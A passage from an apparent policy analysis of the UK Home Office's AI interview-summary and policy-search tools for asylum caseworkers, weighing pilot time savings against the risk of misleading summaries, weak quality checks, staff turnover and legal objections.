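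This rule is hard to reconcile with the time saved. The tool saved 23 minutes, or 32%, so reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without it and 49 minutes with it. For a 50-page transcript, that is a fall from 86 seconds a page to 59. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record.

Another possible explanation is that people can read a long text faster when they know what to expect. Caseworkers in the pilot said the summary refreshed their memory and told them what the claim was about. It may also spare them from going back through the transcript to remember who did what. Someone who interviewed the claimant three weeks earlier might need only a reminder before rereading the important parts closely.

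Many caseworkers may decide the claims of people they interviewed themselves. In a survey by the borders inspectorate in July 2025, 73% said they always or often followed an "interview-decide" model, which presumably means this. These caseworkers have their own memory of the interview, which a faulty summary cannot directly alter, while a caseworker who takes over after a colleague's interview has only the transcript.

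Even a summary used only for orientation can mislead. A caseworker who has read that a claim concerns a militia will look for the militia in the transcript and may skim two sentences about religion. In the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, people judged a case less accurately when they saw the AI's wrong rating first. Reading the transcript before the summary would reduce this risk, but it would remove most of the benefit of a faster first reading.

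The pilot can't show which explanation is right, because average reading times fit both. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed about the summary tool thought it had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people often don't know what influenced them. A summary that tells a caseworker what a claim is about influences at least their starting point.

The Home Office's quality checks on decisions do not cover the summary itself. Norris said that assessors check, as part of the quality framework, whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. But a caseworker who relied on the summary could still quote the transcript in the decision letter, and the assessor would have no obvious way to tell.

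In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers do not have to check the tools' output against the source. Caseworkers must read all the evidence, but they could read every page of the transcript without comparing it with the summary. They would probably still consider the claim properly, but the Home Office would not find out if the summary was bad.

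Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how often bad summaries lead to wrong decisions, which nobody has measured. Suppose 22% of summaries are bad and one in ten of those causes a wrong decision. The tool would then save about 17 hours of caseworkers' time for each wrong decision it caused. If one bad summary in 100 caused a wrong decision, the tool would save about 174 hours for each.

### The caseworkers who have to notice

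*An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the chief inspector of borders and immigration, describes the conditions in which caseworkers would soon have to check the summaries. The inspectors collected most of their evidence between June and December 2025, before the summary tool's rollout, so their findings cannot show how the tool affected decisions.

In the year to October 2025, assessors rated 54% of sampled decisions satisfactory, against a target of 75%. The Home Office's own analysis put the share at 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. Assessors considered the outcome correct in most of the unsatisfactory cases, and classed 6% of all sampled decisions as both unsatisfactory and wrong.

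In another internal check, in August and September 2025, a central casework team looked at 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 (79%) did not contain enough evidence to support a decision, so they were likely to be incorrect. Tuckett warns that this was a limited exercise, and the 47 may not have been typical. But one of the department's checks suggested that 6% of decisions were wrong and another suggested 79%, so it doesn't have a firm standard for judging whether a summary made its decisions worse.

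Senior caseworkers are supposed to recheck the work of the technical specialists who assess quality. Only 38% of 258 secondary assessments of decisions were satisfactory, up from 28% in an earlier, overlapping period, and some units were not doing the rechecks at all. This weakens the pilot's finding that the tool did not affect decisions, because the pilot's dip sample used the same quality assessment system, Calibre. If assessors often overlook faults, two groups of decisions can appear equal in quality when they are not.

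Caseworkers were also short of time. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025. In the inspectors' survey, 84% of caseworkers said that senior managers put quantity ahead of quality, and 11% said managers gave the two equal weight. On a separate question, 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Senior managers told inspectors that they valued both quantity and quality.

The survey probably overstates the discontent somewhat. It received 262 responses, 252 of which covered these questions. The number of staff who left implies a workforce of about 2,000, so roughly one caseworker in eight replied. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to reply. But earlier inspections in 2021 and 2023 also found that staff felt under pressure to put quantity first.

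High turnover also limited caseworkers' experience. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, an annual rate of 42.2%. They had typically been in the job for about 11 months. The Home Office points out that turnover was higher in 2021. In 2023 it recruited more than 800 people quickly, without testing them for the skills the work requires, such as analysing evidence. In the survey, 44% of caseworkers said they had received no mentoring.

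Caseworkers seldom find out about their mistakes. After the Home Office changed its casework software, it could no longer send units the results of appeals, although some units found workarounds. A caseworker who refused the woman in the militia example might never learn that a judge had accepted her account of her uncle's threats, and so would have no reason to distrust the next summary. The Home Office expected to fix the problem by the end of 2025.

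The transcript itself may also be incomplete. If an interviewer cuts off an answer about religion, comparing the summary with the transcript will not show what the claimant left unsaid. When inspectors visited, the standard interview lasted two hours, extendable by 30 minutes, and 77% of surveyed caseworkers disagreed that two hours was enough. The inspectors found cases in which interviewers had asked claimants to limit their answers. The Home Office says a more flexible model has allowed up to three hours since November 2024.

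### The policy search tool

Policy search is easier to check than a summary because its answers refer to published notes on each country, which caseworkers can open. In a pilot from October to December 2024, 50 caseworkers with the tool spent 37 minutes less per case on country research than a comparison group of 30. They reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. A dip sample again found no clear difference in the quality of decisions.

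The pilot's main evidence on accuracy was a survey of users' confidence. Of the 39 people who answered, 79% were confident that the tool represented the policy notes accurately, and 5% (two people) were not. But users who never opened the notes would have had little basis for either view. Comparing a few hundred of the tool's answers with the notes would have given an error rate.

Tuckett found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. In the inspectors' survey, 95 of 252 caseworkers had used it. Of the 138 who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had used, 52% agreed that the tools gave accurate and relevant information, 15% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Some were rating other products, such as Microsoft Copilot, which the Home Office does not allow in asylum interviews or decisions. Inspectors found that staff had used both Copilot and ChatGPT improperly in interviews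 and decision letters.

In April 2026 ministers told Parliament that specialists were still testing the policy tool with the team that writes the policy notes. By August Norris's successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that formal testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The Home Office may have considered the tests complete, but the policy notes and conditions in each country continue to change.

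The Home Office could restart the checks fairly cheaply. The system logs every question caseworkers ask, and Norris said the log is open to audit. If the log also keeps the answers, specialists could draw a random sample and compare each answer with the notes in force on the day it was given.

### The dispute over the tools

Most of the public information about the tools' performance since the rollout comes through Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. The group has an interest in finding fault, and its claim that the tools could have "catastrophic consequences" is a prediction. But the figures from the sample are the Home Office's own and matter regardless of who requested them.

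Open Rights Group also commissioned a legal opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), published in March before the summary tool went into general use. The lawyers mainly argue that caseworkers must by law consider every relevant fact, so a decision may be unlawful if the caseworker relies on a summary that leaves one out. They also argue that the Home Office has a heightened duty to investigate how accurate the tools are, and that its failure to tell claimants about them is "likely to be unlawful".

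The opinion accepts that helping caseworkers consider all the relevant facts as efficiently as possible would almost certainly be a legitimate aim. It objects to saving time without showing that caseworkers still consider those facts. Many of its conclusions depend on how caseworkers use the tools. If they read every transcript in full, the argument about missing facts is much weaker, but the argument about informing claimants is unaffected. The opinion is advice to one side of a dispute, and a court might disagree with it.

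The Home Office has confirmed that it does not specifically tell claimants when it has used AI in considering their claims. Claimants can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary. They are the people most likely to notice an omission, because they know what they said and which part matters most to them. Showing them the summary would take time and require translation, and some would dispute wording that makes no difference. Even so, a trial in which a few hundred claimants or their lawyers marked what was missing from the summaries would test relevance better than the current form does.

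Alsherif and Deen also say the training one minister cited was a generic course, with no details given of its length or content. Norris had told Parliament in April that all caseworkers received comprehensive instruction on the policy tool before it went into use. Open Rights Group considers the official accounts of training contradictory. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office admitted not following the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for departments. The Home Office pointed out that the pilots came before the Playbook, which is true, but it introduced both tools to all caseworkers after the Playbook came out.

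Outsiders can check few of these claims. The Home Office has not published the prompt it uses to generate summaries with GPT-4o, and has disclosed its data protection assessments only in redacted form. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner decided that the Home Office could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots, partly because the information concerned the formulation of policy (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The Commissioner did not rule on whether the evaluation was sound.

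Open Rights Group also doubts that the tools have made the asylum system faster. It calculated that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower on average than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. These figures are weak evidence against the summary tool, because a change in staffing or priorities could easily outweigh 23 minutes a case. Still, they show that the minutes saved in the pilot do not prove that decisions are faster overall.

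No independent inspection of the tools had taken place by October 2026, apart from Tuckett's brief comments on AI. That month the inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the following year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspectorate would not confirm which topics it was considering. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make all asylum decisions, that the tools only help them find their way through interview records and policy, and that it regularly monitors performance. It has also promised to publish updated evaluations.

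### Whether caseworkers had what they needed

A new evaluation could measure how often caseworkers catch a bad summary. Until one does, the evidence shows only how far the Home Office has given caseworkers the four things any check requires.

| Requirement | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| A reference standard | **Partly met.** The transcript can expose a false statement, but specialists have no firm rule for failing a summary that omits an important fact. | **Met.** Caseworkers can compare an answer with the country policy notes. |
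| Access to the evidence | **Partly met.** Caseworkers have the transcript, but the pilot summaries did not show where each statement came from. | **Mostly met.** Answers include references, though users did not always find them sufficient. |
| Time and skill | **Doubtful.** Targets are high, and caseworkers typically leave after about 11 months. | **Doubtful,** for the same reasons, although a policy note is quicker to consult than a long transcript. |
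| The power to act | **Met for the claim.** Caseworkers can disregard a summary, but can only report a fault in the tool to an inbox. | **Met for the claim.** Caseworkers can disregard an answer, but specialists no longer test the tool. |
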